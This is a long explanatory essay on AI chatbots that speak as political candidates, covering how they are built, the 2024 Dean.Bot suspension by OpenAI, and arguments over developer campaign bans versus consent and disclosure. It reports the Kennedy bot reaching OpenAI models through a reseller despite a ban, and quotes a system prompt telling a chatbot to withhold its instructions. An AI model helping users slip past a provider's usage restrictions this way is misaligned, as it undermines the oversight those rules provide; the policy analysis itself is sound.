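# AI developers' bans on political candidate chatbots, and whether the candidate's consent makes them acceptable

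## What a candidate chatbot is, and how the first one was shut down

A candidate chatbot is a conversational AI system that answers voters in the name, voice or persona of a person running for office. Voters type or speak a question, and it replies in the first person as the candidate. It appeals to campaigns because software can hold thousands of conversations at once, while a candidate can hold perhaps a few dozen in a day. In the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, Takahiro Anno, an independent, used an AI avatar to answer 8,600 voters' questions and finished fifth of 56 candidates. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) rates this as perhaps the most effective use of the technology, though his finish doesn't show how many votes the avatar brought him.

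*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) counts three US presidential contenders in the 2024 cycle who had chatbot avatars: Francis Suarez, then mayor of Miami; Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota; and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suspended the Phillips and Kennedy bots. The Phillips bot, Dean.Bot, was suspended first, and the argument over whether AI companies should forbid such bots outright starts from that case. It lasted a few days in January 2024 before OpenAI closed the account behind it, even though the bot carried a notice that it was a machine.

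Other election chatbots look much like candidate chatbots but raise different questions. A voting advice chatbot explains where the parties stand without speaking for any of them. In June 2024, CNN's *Mayor AI?* reported that Victor Miller had recently filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, under the name of a chatbot, VIC, which he said would make all the political decisions. OpenAI shut down his tools too, but Miller was proposing to let the software govern, whereas a candidate chatbot only talks and leaves the governing to the person it imitates.

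### How such a bot works

A candidate chatbot is built on a general language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. The model is not specific to campaigning, and it may contain almost no reliable information about a little-known congressman. A vendor turns it into a candidate chatbot by adding instructions, a collection of the candidate's own words and, often, a voice.

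The instructions, which engineers call a system prompt, are ordinary sentences that the vendor writes and the software places ahead of every conversation, out of the voter's sight. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting advice chatbot for the 2024 European Parliament elections in Germany, includes an annotated translation of one. The prompt first gives the model its role as an adviser to voters, then sets the order of the conversation, the options to offer and the tone. It also instructs the model to tell anyone who asks for the prompt only that it is a helpful chatbot explaining the political landscape. A vendor who wanted a candidate chatbot would replace the adviser with a named politician and tell the model to speak as that politician. The persona takes a paragraph or two of plain language, and whoever writes it decides what the chatbot will emphasize or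 avoid.

The store of speeches works by retrieval. The vendor gathers speeches, interviews and position papers and cuts them into short passages. A second model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a voter asks a question, the software computes its embedding *q* and compares it with the embedding *p* of each stored passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, *q·p* / (|*q*||*p*|), which approaches 1 as the two lists get closer to pointing in the same direction. The software copies the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Delphi's *LLM Orchestration*, a set of lecture slides from the startup that built Dean.Bot, lists prompts, embeddings and a memory layer among the building blocks of such systems. Retrieval by itself doesn't change the model's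 parameters, the numbers it learned in training, although reporters tend to describe these bots as "trained on" a candidate's speeches. This keeps costs down and lets a vendor add a new speech by the next morning.

If the chatbot speaks, a separate model usually turns the finished text into speech, using recordings of the candidate to imitate their voice.

None of this limits the model to things the candidate has said. Retrieval makes some answers likelier than others, but when no stored passage fits the question, the model will still write something plausible. The New Republic's *The A.I. Bot Version of Dean Phillips Is Way Better* reports that Dean.Bot answered a question about deep-fried Twinkies with a harmless reply about how sharing meals brings people together. The reporter then asked whether diversity, equity and inclusion programmes do more harm than good, in the same week that Phillips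 had dropped the phrase from a heading in his online platform. Dean.Bot replied that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks "when done right". In a written statement to The New York Times, Phillips had said that he supported diversity, equity and inclusion, each separately, and then complained about the media's interest in slogans. A voter who asked the bot would have got a clearer commitment than Phillips had been willing to give.

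A vendor can avoid this by giving up free conversation. The Suarez bot, which a super PAC launched in 2023, ran on a product called VideoAsk that steers visitors towards clips prepared in advance. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a question about Suarez's immigration plan brought up a 55-second video on his "Miami Model", with material on unemployment and homicide rates. Staff can check every word of such a tool before a voter hears it, but the tool doesn't answer the voter's question.

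### Who controls what

Several parties stand between the model and the voter, and each controls only part of the result.

| Party | Example | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | What the model will produce; the rules for customers; which accounts stay open |
| Cloud reseller | Microsoft, for the Kennedy bot | Access for its own customers, on its own terms |
| Vendor | Delphi | The choice of model, the persona instructions, the stored passages, the voice; its own rules for clients |
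| Campaign or super PAC | We Deserve Better | Whether to commission a bot, what message it carries, what notice voters see, when to stop |
| Candidate | Dean Phillips | Whether to agree and, if his own campaign is the client, what the bot may say |
| Voter | A visitor to Dean.Bot | Whether to talk to it, what to reveal, how far to believe it |

A developer controls how its models are used mainly through its usage policy, a set of contractual rules that it enforces by warning, limiting or closing accounts. Vendors, campaigns and committees are deployers, which build a product on the model and offer it to the public. Deployers control most of what a voter would care about, such as whether the bot sticks to the candidate's real positions. If a super PAC commissions the bot, the candidate may have hardly more say over it than a voter has, because super PACs, which are US political committees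 that may raise and spend without limit, may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

Companies that sit between a developer and its customers can loosen the developer's rule or add to it. Kennedy's campaign reached OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to the OECD's *RFK Jr. Campaign's AI Chatbot Spreads Misinformation, Circumvents OpenAI Ban* (2024), an incident-log entry with an AI-written summary. Lawfare also traces the bot to Microsoft technology. Such a customer deals with the reseller, and the developer may not know that the customer exists. By contrast, Salesforce (2025), which sells business software that includes other companies' models, forbids customers to use its generative AI services to create or distribute campaign materials for the public.

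The voter sees the least, because the prompt and the choice of model are hidden. The clone's owner may also be following the conversation, since the Delphi slides advertise that owners can view popular topics and trends and step into a conversation at any time.

A developer's ability to enforce its rules depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and deployers reach it over the internet through an account and an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The developer can monitor the traffic and close the account, which stops the product from working until the deployer finds another model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. The developer then has no account to close, though a licence may still set legal conditions. Reports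 from early 2024 use the term "open-source" loosely, probably to mean open-weight.

### Delphi's seventeen clones

Delphi, a company co-founded by Dara Ladjevardian, makes chatbots that answer as a particular person, which it calls clones. Its customers today are mostly coaches, authors and business figures, and Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025) reports that they include Arnold Schwarzenegger. In September 2023, before anyone had hired Ladjevardian to build a candidate chatbot, Delphi launched Chat2024, a website with clones of 17 leading presidential candidates, including Joe Biden and Donald Trump. According to Schreckinger's *Chat2024* (2023), Delphi's team compiled each candidate's video appearances and writings by hand, from at least a hundred sources. The site passed questions through several models, including ones from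 OpenAI and Anthropic, which handled different jobs such as working out what the user wanted to know. Visitors could question one clone, put the same question to all 17, or have two of them debate. The imitations were fairly good but not always faithful. For example, Kennedy's clone defended the right of social media platforms to refuse content, although Kennedy had asked Congress that June to stop platforms from censoring.

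Schreckinger mentions no permission from any of the candidates, and Delphi probably had not asked, given its business plan. Ladjevardian hoped the clones would catch the attention of campaigns, which would then pay to host them on their own sites and to have voters' questions analysed as a gauge of public opinion. Some of the 17 candidates may have been willing, but Delphi seems to have cloned them first and meant to ask later. By August 2024 Ladjevardian held a stricter standard, which Chat2024 would not have met. He said in Cerebral Valley's *Delphi* (2024) that only the person concerned could create a clone, that he checked every one by hand, and that making bots of people without their permission was wrong for his business.

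Dean.Bot was, as far as anyone has reported, the first candidate chatbot whose maker lost access to a model because of it. Cuenco (2024) wrongly called it the first candidate bot capable of free-flowing conversation, reasoning that Delphi's earlier political bots could give only pre-written answers. Four months earlier, Schreckinger had asked Chat2024 his own questions and got fresh replies in text and synthetic voice. The bot that gave pre-written answers was the Suarez bot, which ran on another company's product.

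### Dean.Bot, January 2024

Phillips entered the Democratic primary in October 2023 against a sitting president and attracted little notice. In early December two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, formed a super PAC, We Deserve Better, to help him. Krisiloff had been chief of staff to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He told The Washington Post that Altman had met Phillips but had no part in the super PAC, according to The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction*. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman gave the super PAC $1 million.

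We Deserve Better hired Delphi, and the bot opened to the public at Dean.Bot in the week before the New Hampshire primary of 23 January. It imitated Phillips's voice and drew on his speeches and interviews. On their web page, quoted in *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* (2024), its makers imagined that within five years anyone could talk to their president through AI, and that the president would learn from the pooled conversations. In Campaigns & Elections' *Don’t Mock that Dean Phillips AI Chatbot. Learn From It*, Colin Delany allowed that a talking bot might help voters with poor sight, but thought that Phillips's trouble was getting anyone to pay attention to him.

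Before talking to the bot, visitors had to acknowledge a notice. It introduced "an AI voice bot of Congressman Dean Phillips", called it a fun educational tool, warned that it might say things that were wrong or "shouldn't be said", and advised taking its answers with a grain of salt. When The New Republic's reporter told the bot that he preferred it to the real Phillips, it replied that it was not the actual Phillips. This made it very clear that the voice belonged to a machine. But full disclosure also means telling voters who is responsible for the system, and the notice said only that "we" had made the bot, without mentioning a super PAC or Delphi.

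By Thursday 18 January, The Washington Post had asked Krisiloff about OpenAI's ban on campaign uses, and he told the paper that he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT in the bot with open-source models. Late on Friday, after the Post's article had appeared, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi then disabled the bot. Spectrum News, which gives the fullest order of events, reports that Delphi switched off the open-source version that night, and AI News (2024) also says the bot ran briefly on open-source tools. If so, the bot had already stopped using OpenAI's models, and the suspension worked because Delphi wanted to stay on good terms with its supplier. Delphi had built other clones partly on OpenAI's models, so it had more to lose than one client.

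OpenAI said the developer had been "knowingly violating" its API usage policies, "which disallow political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent". Fox Business, citing the Post, called the ban OpenAI's first move against what the company saw as misuse of its tools in a political campaign. Delphi said on Sunday that it had mistakenly believed OpenAI's terms allowed a committee supporting Phillips to make a clone of him, and it apologised to OpenAI and We Deserve Better. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*, Ladjevardian added that he had not understood that the super PAC "may not and did not" coordinate with candidates or seek their permission. He refunded the committee's money. Delphi also rewrote its terms to bar political organisations and individuals from its platform, which closed off the market that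 Chat2024 had been meant to open.

OpenAI's "knowingly" and Delphi's "by mistake" contradict each other, and the public record does not settle which is right. Delany agreed with OpenAI that the ban was easy to find and that the company had repeated it earlier that month. But Delphi's excuse addresses only half of OpenAI's complaint. A misunderstanding about super PACs might explain why Delphi thought it had Phillips's blessing, but it does not explain the campaigning, which OpenAI's policy forbade whether Phillips approved or not.

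Dean.Bot seems never to have come back. On Monday its page displayed a notice about technical difficulties and the message "DeanBot is away campaigning right now!" It was still missing on the day of the primary, Moran (2024) reported in *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden*. She noted that no federal rule at the time prohibited AI in campaigning, so the decision had been OpenAI's to make. Phillips took about 20% of the vote. Two days after the primary, Cuenco wrote that the bot remained offline, though Krisiloff had hinted at a revival on open-source software. A year later, Jackson and Harper mentioned a return only for the Kennedy bot, which switched to another model provider.

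On the weekend that Dean.Bot disappeared, New Hampshire residents were complaining of robocalls that urged them not to vote, in what sounded like an artificial copy of Biden's voice. Almost any rule would forbid those calls, because they hid what they were and imitated Biden against his own interests. Dean.Bot is a harder case because it disclosed that it was a machine and argued for the candidate it imitated, and the main thing it lacked was his permission.

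Suppose Phillips had consented: his own campaign commissioned the bot, he approved the persona and source material, and the notice named everyone responsible. Nobody could then object that the bot impersonated him without consent, but they could still object that it was used for campaigning. The same objection would apply today, since OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still lists public-facing campaign chatbots among prohibited uses. Such a rule is a campaign ban, meaning that it forbids a type of campaign use even if nobody is deceived and the candidate agrees. A developer could instead adopt a deception rule, which forbids campaign uses only when they mislead people about who is speaking, whether it is a machine, or what is true. Under a deception rule, the approved bot could run as long as it stayed truthful. If the candidate agrees and voters are told what the bot is, is anyone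 wronged, and should a developer still refuse to allow it?

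## The case for a ban by the developer

OpenAI would refuse a candidate chatbot even if the candidate consented. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid political campaigning, along with lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to keep people from voting. The campaigning clause has no exemption for a candidate who agrees or for a bot that carries a notice. Consent does matter elsewhere in the policies, which forbid using a person's likeness, including their voice, without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

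The case for a ban is that the company that supplies the model should not allow candidate chatbots for now, even if the candidate and the voter both consent. Supporters of a ban can accept that some of these chatbots do no harm. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) grants that AI tools offer "real opportunities for people to engage others in new ways".

### What OpenAI allows and forbids

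The policy does not define "political campaigning", but OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines it as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging", in text, sound or pictures, that argues for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, directly or by implication. OpenAI does not specify how many messages count as scaled. Instead, it tells campaigns to look at their workflow, which breaks the rule if it creates or adapts scaled messaging or automates sending it.

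Campaign staff may still use the models for most office work, including internal memos, event planning, summaries of polls and public records, budgets, coding, cybersecurity and legal compliance. They may also have a model draft or edit a speech, or suggest slogans, as long as a person will deliver the words. They may not use the models to produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts, or to decide which voter or donor should get which message. OpenAI forbids messages written for individuals or segments of the electorate "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", and forbids public-facing campaign chatbots outright. The rule applies to every user, including super PACs and volunteers as well as the official campaign.

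OpenAI allows its models to help write a televised speech that may reach millions of people but forbids using them for a fundraising email to a few hundred supporters, so audience size can't explain where it draws the line. The better explanation, which OpenAI only hints at with its phrase "human-directed work", is that needing a person to deliver the words slows everything down. A candidate can give only a few speeches a day, and reporters and opponents can usually hear them. A chatbot gives each voter a different answer in private, and nobody on the campaign reads most of those answers before the voter does.

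### Four requests

Imagine a candidate for a state senate seat, and four people who want to use OpenAI's models on her behalf in the same week.

- (a) Her speechwriter wants a draft of a speech on housing, which she will deliver.
- (b) Her campaign wants a chatbot on its website that answers voters in her voice. She has approved the persona and the source material, and a notice tells visitors that they are talking to an AI system run by her campaign.
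- (c) Some supporters want to put up the same bot without asking her. Their notice tells visitors that it is an AI system.
- (d) A consultant wants a bot that texts voters on her behalf and hides that it is a machine.

| Request | Under OpenAI's rule | Under a deception rule |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Speech draft | Allowed | Allowed |
| (b) Authorised, disclosed website bot | Forbidden, as a public-facing campaign chatbot | Allowed while its answers are true |
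| (c) Same bot from supporters, unauthorised | Forbidden, as a public-facing campaign chatbot and perhaps also as impersonation | Depends on whether the notice makes clear who is behind it and that she did not approve it |
| (d) Text bot that hides what it is | Forbidden, as automated outreach and as deceit | Forbidden |

The speechwriter could still break the rules by having the model turn the housing speech into forty emails for forty kinds of voter. Those would be segmented messages, even if he edited them carefully. OpenAI's separate rule against deceit would prohibit the consultant's bot even without a campaign ban.

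In request (c), the ban on campaigning protects the candidate where the clauses about consent and deceit may not. The likeness clause covers only uses that both lack consent and could confuse people about what is authentic, and a bot with a prominent notice might not confuse anyone. OpenAI also forbids impersonation, but its policy doesn't define the word. Without the campaigning clause, the supporters could argue that their labelled bot was within the rules even though the candidate objected to it.

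### How the wording changed

OpenAI has banned the use of its products for campaigning since at least the autumn of 2022. One list of banned uses from that time grouped "political campaigns" with adult content, spam and hateful content, according to the New York Times article *A Campaign Aide Didn’t Write That Email. A.I. Did* (Goldmacher, 2023). In February 2023, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) ruled out "political campaigning or lobbying" without elaborating. A separate rule in the same text required products that simulate a living person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". That rule alone would have allowed an authorised clone of a politician or a labelled clone of an unwilling one.

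OpenAI revised the text in March 2023, after The New York Times contacted it, to prohibit "generating high volumes of campaign materials". Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told Goldmacher that campaigns could use the tools to campaign, but that the company was trying to stop "the scaled use". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the revised policy also covered chatbots that give out campaign information or engage in advocacy, and materials aimed at particular demographic groups. So OpenAI had ruled out campaign chatbots about ten months before Delphi launched Dean.Bot.

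The word "scaled" was unclear from the start. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user pointed out that most political fundraising emails are written by fundraising firms, each working for dozens of campaigns. It was therefore unclear whether such a firm would be working at scale even if each client was not. The user also noticed that OpenAI's sharing and publication policy still disallowed all content related to political campaigns.

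OpenAI rewrote the clause again on 10 January 2024. The version that the Mozilla Foundation quotes bans political campaigning and lobbying, "including generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) quotes the same words beside a similar ban that Anthropic had at the time. The clause no longer mentioned chatbots, but five days later OpenAI (2024) published its plans for that year's elections, in which it said it did not let builders make chatbots that "pretend to be real people (e.g., candidates)". It did not mention consent there. But when it suspended Delphi's account that same week, it complained of impersonation "without consent". The two statements left it unclear whether OpenAI would have allowed a chatbot to impersonate a candidate who had consented.

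OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, merged the company's rules into a single set for all its products and shortened the clause to "political campaigning". Those words appear under the heading "Empower people", in a passage about letting people make decisions about their lives and communities without manipulation. OpenAI moved the details to the help article, which had its present lists by September 2026. On 20 October, two weeks before the US midterms, OpenAI confirmed the ban on scaled messaging, expressly mentioned images and video, and repeated that it would not run political ads.

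The November 2026 policy repeats the 2025 campaigning clause word for word, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to it. But the new policy adds a passage that allows OpenAI to exempt a specific partner from a rule after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Its example is national security work. Under this wording a campaign could also apply, although OpenAI has not invited any to.

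### Unknown persuasive power

OpenAI has changed its reasons for the rule more than the rule itself. In January 2024 it wrote that it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion" and would not allow campaigning applications "until we know more".

This is quite a good argument for caution. A chatbot can adapt to each voter as the conversation goes on, which a leaflet can't do. The conversations are private, so opponents don't hear the chatbot's claims and can't answer them. If the bots turn out to shift many votes, researchers will probably establish it after the count, and the election won't be rerun on those grounds. While they wait, campaigns would go without a tool that none of them had a few years ago. Some early evidence also suggested that recipients could not easily filter out machine-written political messages. Semafor describes an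 experiment in which Cornell researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators, who were "only slightly less likely" to answer the automated ones. However, the experiment measured replies, not whether the emails changed legislators' minds.

The argument also applies to chatbots that are labelled and have the candidate's approval. Voters who read the label learn what they are talking to, but not how good it is at changing their minds. The candidate's consent protects voters even less, because the candidate gains if the chatbot persuades them.

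This argument weakens as researchers learn more about AI persuasion. They have run large experiments since it was made, and a company can't keep citing an open question without saying what answer would satisfy it. OpenAI's 2026 statements on campaigning no longer give this reason.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires before releasing a model. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list, saying it would instead address it through the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

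This made the campaign ban more important. Under the 2023 framework, a high enough persuasion score could in principle have held up a model's release. Now no persuasion score triggers any action under the framework, and OpenAI relies partly on rules about what customers may not build. A defender of the ban can fairly argue against repeal that it is one of the few safeguards left. But the change makes the original reason for the ban harder to maintain. If OpenAI was keeping campaigns out until it knew more about persuasion, it is strange that it stopped treating persuasion as a capability to track before release. OpenAI may well still study persuasion, but it hasn't said which result would lead it to lift the ban.

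### Time to adapt

OpenAI now justifies its limits on campaign uses by saying they will "give the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI". It adds in its election statement that campaigns, companies and policymakers are still developing norms for AI in politics.

This reason would still hold if chatbots were found to persuade no better than leaflets. Voters don't yet know whether a promise from a candidate's bot binds the candidate. Reporters have no settled way to check what a bot has told ten thousand people separately. Even honest labels can fail to prevent confusion while the technology is unfamiliar. Tommy Vietor, a former spokesman for Barack Obama, made a fake recording of Joe Biden phoning in to the podcast Vietor co-hosts. Goldmacher reports that the show clearly labelled it as AI but that some online commenters still seemed confused. That was one joke in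 early 2023, so it proves little about voters today, but time might reduce this kind of confusion.

But people mostly adapt to things they encounter. If every developer followed OpenAI, voters would get no practice in questioning a candidate's bot, and legislators would have only hypothetical bots to regulate. OpenAI introduced its ban "until we know more", and the ban has now lasted through a presidential election and a midterm, but OpenAI has set no date or conditions for lifting it. The two federal bills it supports don't set any conditions either. One would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and the other would require a federal commission to report on voluntary guidelines for election offices. If Congress passed both, an authorised and truthful candidate chatbot would remain lawful under them, and OpenAI would still have to decide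 whether society had adapted enough to lift the ban.

### The cost of judging each campaign

The most practical reason for a ban may be that a rule against deception is hard to enforce properly, though OpenAI doesn't give this reason in its policies. For every candidate chatbot, the developer would have to find out whether the candidate really authorised it, whether voters can see what it is, and whether its answers are true. Delphi got the first of these wrong for a single candidate, and a developer would have to get it right in thousands of local races, many in countries whose election law its staff don't know.

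Checking the answers would be even harder. Convos, a company that builds chatbots for campaigns, worked for a Democratic-aligned committee in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. According to Deseret News (2026), it texted more than a million voters and generated over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. At roughly 500 conversations a day, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 40 hours a day for this one client. Reviewers could read a sample, but they would miss some false answers, and corrections after polling day would do little good. Under a campaign ban, a reviewer only has to recognise a public-facing campaign chatbot.

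The exceptions in the November 2026 policy weaken this argument somewhat, because OpenAI evidently can examine a partner, its safeguards and its promises when it wants to. But examining a handful of government agencies with long contracts is much less work than examining the campaigns in an election season, and a company that approved some campaigns and turned away others would soon have to explain its choices.

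### Even treatment of all parties

With a ban, OpenAI doesn't have to give those explanations. The company has not defended the ban in these terms; its closest statement is a promise to monitor its models for bias and keep ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral". Suppose a candidate sincerely believes a false claim about crime, and her authorised bot repeats it. If OpenAI banned only deception, it would have to either shut down a faithful imitation of her because of what she believes or let its model spread the claim. If it shut down a Republican's bot in October but let a Democrat's bot keep spreading a false claim, many people would call it partisan. Under a campaign ban, OpenAI doesn't have to judge either candidate's beliefs.

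The Dean.Bot case shows how awkward it could be for a developer to decide which campaign bots to allow. If OpenAI had judged each bot on its merits, approving Dean.Bot would have looked like a favour to Krisiloff, Altman's former chief of staff, and rejecting it might have looked like help for the sitting president.

A ban that applies to every candidate can still affect some more than others. Biden had little need of a chatbot to get attention, while outsiders such as Phillips and Anno had more use for one. If cheap chatbots help obscure candidates most, banning them favours the well known and the well funded. Defenders of the ban can answer that rich campaigns would buy better chatbots. There is too little experience so far to show which effect is larger.

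### The company's own exposure

Malfacini explained the company's earlier thinking to The Washington Post in 2023, in remarks that Engadget quotes. She said politics was "an area of heightened risk" and "We as a company simply don't want to wade into those waters."

An episode from May 2023 suggests how much this mattered. FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells data to lobbyists, said in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the "lobbying and advocacy industry" and to "enhance political participation". Semafor reported that OpenAI told the company it could not advertise ChatGPT for politics. The lines were removed from the release, and an editor's note was added saying that clients could use ChatGPT only for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules.

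The release had described two products together. VoterVoice helps well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of messages to elected officials. SmartCheck used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their emails, including the subject lines and the number of links. OpenAI raised no objection to SmartCheck but acted on the way FiscalNote had advertised ChatGPT. Semafor called this the first known case of OpenAI policing how others advertise its technology.

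A company is entitled to stay out of a business that might damage it, much as a printer may turn down election posters. But this reason shows only that the ban is prudent for OpenAI. It gives voters and candidates no reason to think the bot is wrong, and it gives a developer more willing to risk the damage no reason to adopt the same rule.

### The honest uses it catches

A ban this broad is bound to stop people who are deceiving nobody, and it has affected someone who wasn't campaigning. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (Savoy, 2024) compares the style of real State of the Union addresses with that of machine-written ones. Savoy had two OpenAI models write addresses in the style of six presidents from Reagan to Biden, ten versions of each, 740 in all. One of his prompts began "I'm Ronald Reagan, President of the United States of America", although Reagan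 left office in 1989. OpenAI warned Savoy that it had found requests that broke its rules on political campaigning, and gave him three days to fix the problem.

OpenAI told Semafor in 2023 that it was building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch violators by flagging requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to elections or lobbying. Whether or not it flagged Savoy, any detector that works from volume and topic will have trouble distinguishing a linguist's requests from a campaign's. Malfacini acknowledged the general problem when she told The Washington Post that she didn't want the safeguards to block materials for disease-prevention campaigns.

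Real campaigns lose more from a ban, since AI can help them raise more money per hour of work. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) describes tests in which Tech for Campaigns compared fundraising emails written by people alone with emails written with AI's help. The emails written with Google's Bard brought in 3.5 times more dollars per hour of work across 16 campaigns, and those written with ChatGPT brought in 4.4 times more in a batch of 25 emails for four Virginia House campaigns. A person always reviewed and edited the AI-aided emails. They were not necessarily more persuasive, because the hourly gain may come mostly from faster drafting. Faster drafting is a fairly innocent benefit, and it is most valuable to small campaigns with few staff. OpenAI now prohibits its customers from creating campaign emails.

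Candidate chatbots also have honest uses. Convos' co-founder, Carroll, told Deseret News that the product is "just as much a tool for the voter", because anyone who gets a text can write back at any time and get an immediate answer to a question, though only about one text in a hundred led to a conversation. The rule would forbid a service like this on OpenAI's models, however accurate its answers.

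Defenders of the ban can concede all of this. A speed limit also stops careful drivers, and a legislature keeps it because police can't test each driver's judgement. OpenAI has also reduced the damage by defining campaigning more narrowly: Savoy's speeches for past presidents were not advocacy for anyone's election, so under the 2026 definition they should pass. What remains is a trade-off, which one can write down roughly. Let *h* be the share of proposed candidate chatbots that are honest, and *b* the benefit of each honest one. A ban gives up *hb* for the average bot. If the developer checks bots individually instead, it pays a cost *c* for each, and some dishonest bots slip through that a ban would have stopped. Let *m* be the share of dishonest bots that do so and *H* the harm that each one causes. The ban does better when

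*c* + (1 − *h*)*mH* > *hb*

Nobody has measured these quantities, but the inequality shows where the two sides disagree. Someone who fears mass persuasion thinks that *H* is very large, so that even a few dishonest bots outweigh many useful ones. If nearly all the bots are honest, *h* is close to 1 and the harm term almost disappears. The ban is then justified only if checking a bot costs more than the bot is worth. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when a language model can compare thousands of transcripts with a candidate's published positions. The developer also pays *c*, while voters and campaigns lose *b*, so a self-interested company may keep a ban long after the inequality stops justifying it.

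## The case that consent and disclosure are enough

Some critics of the bans think a candidate chatbot wrongs nobody if the candidate has authorised it and voters know what it is, so developers should let campaigns build them. They object that a ban stops honest bots along with dishonest ones, which its defenders accept in order to have a rule they can enforce.

Wright (2024), in *AI Gets Political*, an issue of his newsletter, came close to this view a week after OpenAI suspended Delphi's account. Dean.Bot might herald an age of "surrogate candidate bots", he wrote, "but so long as they're labeled as such, how bad would that be?" He was more worried about "incognito bots" that pass for people on social media. According to a machine-written summary of The Washington Post's report, posted by the bot AutoTL;DR, Dean.Bot's supporters, including We Deserve Better, one of its makers, argued that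 such bots could educate voters in an entertaining way if people used them appropriately.

Neither Wright nor the super PAC set out a full argument, but one can be put together from what they said:

1. Impersonating a candidate can wrong the candidate, whose name and voice somebody else is using, and the voters it deceives.
2. If the candidate consents, the use of her name and voice does not wrong her.
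3. If voters know that they are talking to a machine, and who is responsible for it, the impersonation does not deceive them.
4. Campaigning is lawful and valuable, so asking for votes is not a wrong in itself.
5. An authorised, disclosed candidate chatbot therefore wrongs nobody.

Requiring both consent and disclosure is stricter than some similar positions. Wright mentioned only the label, and OpenAI's February 2023 rule on simulating living people would have accepted either consent or a label. The two conditions protect different people, the candidate and the voters. A clearly labelled clone of an unwilling candidate deceives nobody but still uses her voice against her wishes. If a candidate hires a consultant to text voters with a disguised bot, the candidate has consented to deceiving them.

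### Who else a bot can wrong

The first premise leaves some people out. Suppose an authorised, labelled bot falsely tells a voter that the candidate's opponent voted to close the county hospital. The claim wrongs the opponent, who never consented, and misleads the voter, even though he knew he was talking to a machine.

The obvious fix is to require the bot to be truthful as well, as a deception rule does. I don't think anyone who holds the view would object. But this makes the view much less simple than "consent plus a label", because a developer can check consent and the label once, before the bot opens to the public, while it can check truthfulness only answer by answer.

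### Speechwriters, surrogates and volunteers

Politicians already use words written by other people and have others speak on their behalf. Speechwriters are the most familiar example. If this is acceptable, it would be odd to object when software does the same work with the candidate's consent. Wright's word "surrogate" suggests a comparison with the people who already do this work, as does the phrase "AI campaign volunteer callers" in The Nation (2024).

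| Who or what speaks | Speaks as the candidate? | Does someone approve the words first? | Can hold thousands of private conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate delivering a speechwriter's text | Yes | Yes, the candidate | No |
| Surrogate | No | Usually not | No |
| Volunteers with a script | No | The script, but not answers to questions | Yes, with enough volunteers |
| Suarez bot, with prepared clips | Yes | Yes, the staff | Yes |
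| Free-flowing bot such as Dean.Bot | Yes | No | Yes |

A candidate can read a speechwriter's draft and cut what she dislikes, and by delivering the rest she makes the words her own. But a chatbot that composes its own replies sends them to voters before anyone on the campaign has read them. When The New Republic's reporter asked Dean.Bot about diversity programmes, it endorsed them more plainly than Phillips had been willing to that week. Phillips could have cut the same sentence from a speechwriter's draft. The comparison with speechwriters therefore supports bots like Suarez's, which play approved clips, but gives little support to bots that compose their own replies.

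A surrogate is someone, often a spouse or a fellow politician, who campaigns on a candidate's behalf. Surrogates improvise, as chatbots do and speechwriters don't. But a surrogate speaks under her own name. When she says "he wants to cut the tax", listeners allow for the chance that she is wrong. If she is, the campaign can disown the remark, and she bears some of the embarrassment. A candidate chatbot says "I want to cut the tax", so there is no other speaker to whom a mistake can be attributed. A vendor could fix this quite easily by having the bot talk about the candidate in the third person. It would then no longer imitate the candidate, but it could still give most of the same information.

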